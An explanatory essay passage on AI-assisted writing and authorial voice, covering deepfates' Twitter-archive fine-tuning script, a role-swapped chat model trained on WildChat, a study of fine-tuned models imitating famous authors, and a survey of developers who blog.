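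deepfates is generous with credit to people. *Hacker in Residence* names the people behind the WorldSim demonstration, and on the *Member of Technical Staff* page deepfates names the partners in the mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither page has anything about crediting a model for its wording, and deepfates doesn't appear to have published a policy on it. It's tempting to read the mock file as a hint that deepfates enjoys keeping people guessing, but deepfates may simply never have thought a horror story needed a label.

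A label that only mentions AI wouldn't tell readers much. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, complains that most disclosures leave out what the AI did, where it did it, and how anyone reviewed the output. Xexéo proposes describing the form, generation and evaluation of a text separately, for the whole document or for parts as small as a paragraph. This could distinguish a chapter a model drafted from one it proofread, but it would be too coarse for the ferry piece, where the woman and the model share a single sentence.

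A loom that labels each passage with its author, as coloom does, could give more detail. The woman could send the paper her whole tree along with the finished piece. Few readers would want to look through it, but an editor could, and would learn about the dog before the town did.

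## Training a model on one's own posts, and what happens to voice

It is even harder to tell who wrote a sentence when the model has learned to write from the person's own posts. On November 17, 2024, deepfates published a program on GitHub that prepares posts for this, *Convert your twitter archive into a training dataset and markdown files*. Its stated purpose is "fine-tuning a language model on your personality". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, here a selection of one person's tweets. A copy of the announcement in *Research Notes* credits the program to "web weaver", but the code is on deepfates' account and does what the announcement describes, so web weaver was presumably a display name.

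### From archive to double

Twitter, now X, lets users download an archive of their account. It includes their own posts and the posts they liked, but not the other posts they replied to. This makes it harder to train a chatbot, which needs both sides of an exchange, so deepfates' script searches the likes for posts the user replied to.

Suppose the woman in the harbor town has been on Twitter for years. A neighbor once asked, "What are they doing with the old ticket office?" She liked the post and replied, "Turning it into a café. You still can't get anywhere from it." The script finds the neighbor's post among her likes and saves it with her reply as a training example. It labels the question "user" and the reply "assistant", the two roles in a chat model's training data. It puts the same instruction above every example: "You have been uploaded to the internet".

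Her other posts fare differently:

| In her archive | What the script does with it |
|---|---|
| A thread of her own posts | Joins them into one "assistant" message, with no "user" message before it |
| A post on its own | Saves it as readable text but omits it from the training data |
| A reply to a post she didn't like | Usually omits it from both |
| A retweet | Omits it from both |

Relying on likes biases the data. She probably liked more posts by her friends than by the councillor who closed the ferry, so the data leaves out most of her arguments with him or her, and the model may write more kindly than she does. The data also leaves out her one-liners, which many people would consider the main point of Twitter. The script removes links, hashtags and account names, and turns line breaks within a training post into spaces, which would spoil the layout of a poem. If she liked one of her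 own posts, the script labels it "user", as if somebody else had written it.

Weights & Biases' *Hugging Tweets* describes an earlier program that took nearly the opposite approach. The program trained a small GPT-2 model on single tweets separated by a marker, and shuffled them on every pass so that the model wouldn't learn connections between unrelated tweets. This can teach a model what someone's tweets look like, while deepfates' data can also teach it how the person answers other people and how one of their posts leads to the next.

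The script only prepares the data. Less than an hour later deepfates posted a second one that converts the file to another common format, and the user then has to run a training program on it. For each example, that program normally computes how probable the model finds the person's actual reply, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is everything before the reply and yₜ is the reply's t-th token. If the model first gives "café" a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, it adds only 1.6. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments favor whatever the woman's replies have in common.

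Afterwards someone asks her double whether the harbor wall is safe to walk on, and it answers, "Perfectly safe. It's the sea you want to watch." It has learned her habit of giving an answer and then taking most of it back, but nothing about the wall.

deepfates seems to have had a double before publishing the script. The announcement replies to someone who wanted to build "a clone of myself like yours", which fits the chatbot "avatar" that deepfates lists on GitHub. Neither source explains how deepfates built it, or whether an earlier version of the script played a part.

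### You are the assistant now

In this kind of data, the "assistant" label marks the side of the exchange that the model learns to write, whether or not that side is the one helping. In *Member of Technical Staff*, deepfates describes an experiment called "You are the assistant now", which gave the label to the people who wanted help. deepfates swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels throughout a collection of ChatGPT conversations, then fine-tuned Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the result.

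The conversations probably came from WildChat, since deepfates uploaded several datasets called "wildchat-reversed" to Hugging Face in August 2025, the largest with about 511,000 rows. WildChat has a million conversations. *Wild Chat* explains that they were collected from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

If someone asks for a cover letter, gets one, and replies "less desperate", a chat model trained on that conversation would normally learn to write the letter. If the user and assistant labels are swapped, it learns to write the request and the complaint instead. deepfates' model also sends the first message, "demanding things of you".

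The swap works because a language model treats both sides' words in much the same way. The LessWrong essay *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* discusses this symmetry, and others have used it too. WildChat's creators trained a model that could predict either side. In *Tcurtsni* ("instruct" backwards), an app by the crypt keeper, the model asks questions and a person answers them. Microsoft Research later released UserLM-8b, which also learned from users' turns.

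Suppose the reversed model prompts the woman for two hundred wistful words about a ferry. She writes them, and it prompts her for more about the captain. She wrote every word of the piece, but as a ghostwriter, because the model's dozen or so words set the subject, length and mood. deepfates doesn't draw a lesson for writing from the experiment, but one can infer that the leader of a collaboration need not write most of the text. The same is true of an ordinary chat, where the person leads with a short request.

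The model leads only in a limited sense, though. It has no use for two hundred words about a ferry, and the woman can close the window. It gives orders because it was trained on messages from many people who wanted things from ChatGPT, just as a chatbot's usual deference comes from training. In textile neither side has to give orders, and the woman leads as long as she is willing to reject the model's suggestions.

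### Whether a model can catch a voice

Models seem to recognize a voice more easily than they imitate it. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article it had never seen, but its attempt to continue the article was less impressive. Fine-tuning may help. In *I fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on my blog*, Nottingham is pleased with the results so far, though that is one writer's opinion of a single model.

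In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger test. They asked 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers got 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed description of the excerpt's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

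The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt or, when shown the author's original passage, the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its ratio is (p / (1 − p))², so a ratio of 8.16 means that the AI excerpt won about 74 percent of the time. Converted in this way, the results show how often readers chose the AI excerpt:

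| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the style that chat models share. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between how detectable a prompted excerpt was and how little the MFA writers liked it, but almost none of that link after fine-tuning.

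The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, so their results are less reliable than the size of the group suggests. The paper's first version, whose abstract Hindi (2025) reprints in *Focus on AI*, had 159 judges in all, and its general readers had mixed opinions of the prompted models. The MFA writers' preferences were the same in both versions.

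This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can imitate Sally Rooney, one of the 30 authors, better than a talented graduate student can. But nobody asked Rooney whether she would have written the excerpt. The woman in the harbor town would compare her double with herself, which is a harder test.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each author's books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They also gave the model a description of the content when they tested it. So the results are about imitating an author's manner, whereas a model of someone's personality, like her double, must also come up with the opinions.

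A model trained on one's own posts would usually have less text to learn from than the models in the paper. Judging by the prices in the paper, the smallest training run covered nearly 900,000 tokens. Someone with 10,000 posts of 30 tokens each has 300,000, before the script discards any. The amount of text made little difference among the 30 authors studied, but that doesn't show how little would be enough.

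*Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts* reports a 2026 survey of 181 developers who blog, conducted on social media and Discord. Of those who had used a model for drafts, 13 percent said the drafts sounded like them, and 11 percent said the drafts captured their thinking. Among those who gave the model a rough draft of their own, the figures were 24 and 18 percent, still low given that they had already written the post once. In that group, 85 percent substantially changed the model's version, and another 11 percent rewrote it completely.

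The survey doesn't contradict the experiment. It has no separate figure for models that people trained on their own writing, and the MFA writers in the experiment also judged prompted models unfavorably. Bloggers could also compare a draft with what they meant to say, which strangers comparing two excerpts couldn't do. Still, the respondents were volunteers, some with strong feelings about AI writing, and the survey began as a "cry of frustration" at blogs that seemed AI-written. Among those who always used a model for drafts, 40 percent had never written blog posts before, so it's unclear what voice they were comparing the drafts with.

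### Voice as something that changes

In both the experiment and the survey, the writer already has a voice, and the model either reproduces it or doesn't. In *Member of Technical Staff*, deepfates writes that a lot of alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people want, is about control and "locking in human preferences and values". At Upward Spiral, deepfates instead studies coevolution, in which people change along with the AI.

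Hua Shen and colleagues make a similar complaint in a position paper whose abstract appears in Hindi's roundup. They reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that researchers have neglected how people adapt to AI. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, proposes that relationships of this kind depend on how well each side predicts the other. People have generally predicted their animals, plants and tools better than these could predict them. A model that someone has trained on their own posts is unusual because it learned to predict its owner.

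deepfates doesn't appear to have published anything on what coevolution means for a writer's voice, so any application to it is an inference. The archive script fits the idea of locking in quite well, since it turns years of posts into a fixed portrait. The person who asked deepfates for a clone wanted to use one that way, so that an older self could talk to a younger one. But a writer who keeps using the portrait may start to change with it.

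Suppose one in ten of the woman's posts contains a joke about tickets, and her double makes the joke just as often. She is fond of it, so she is twice as likely to keep a generated post with the joke as one without. If she trains each new double only on the posts she kept from the last one, the odds of a ticket joke rise from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and then 8:9. After three rounds, 8 of every 17 generated posts contain it. By choosing what she liked every time, she has ended up with a parody of herself. Mixing in new posts that she wrote alone would slow this down.

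Seeing a machine make the ticket joke could instead put her off it for good. Some of the developers in the survey use models somewhat similarly. One wants to see how a model would treat a topic to avoid thinking about it in an "average" way. Another heavily rewrites the model's drafts but finds that "it helps to have something you hate".

Neither the survey nor the experiment can show which of these is more common. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave readers finished excerpts, so no writer picked among branches or edited a continuation, and the survey asked people about their drafts only once. To find out, researchers would need samples of what people write alone, before and after a year or so of working with a model, and similar samples from people who worked without one. A loom would help because it keeps the rejected passages. It would be a bad sign if the woman went back to an old tree after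 a year and now preferred the sentence about "a time of change for the whole community".
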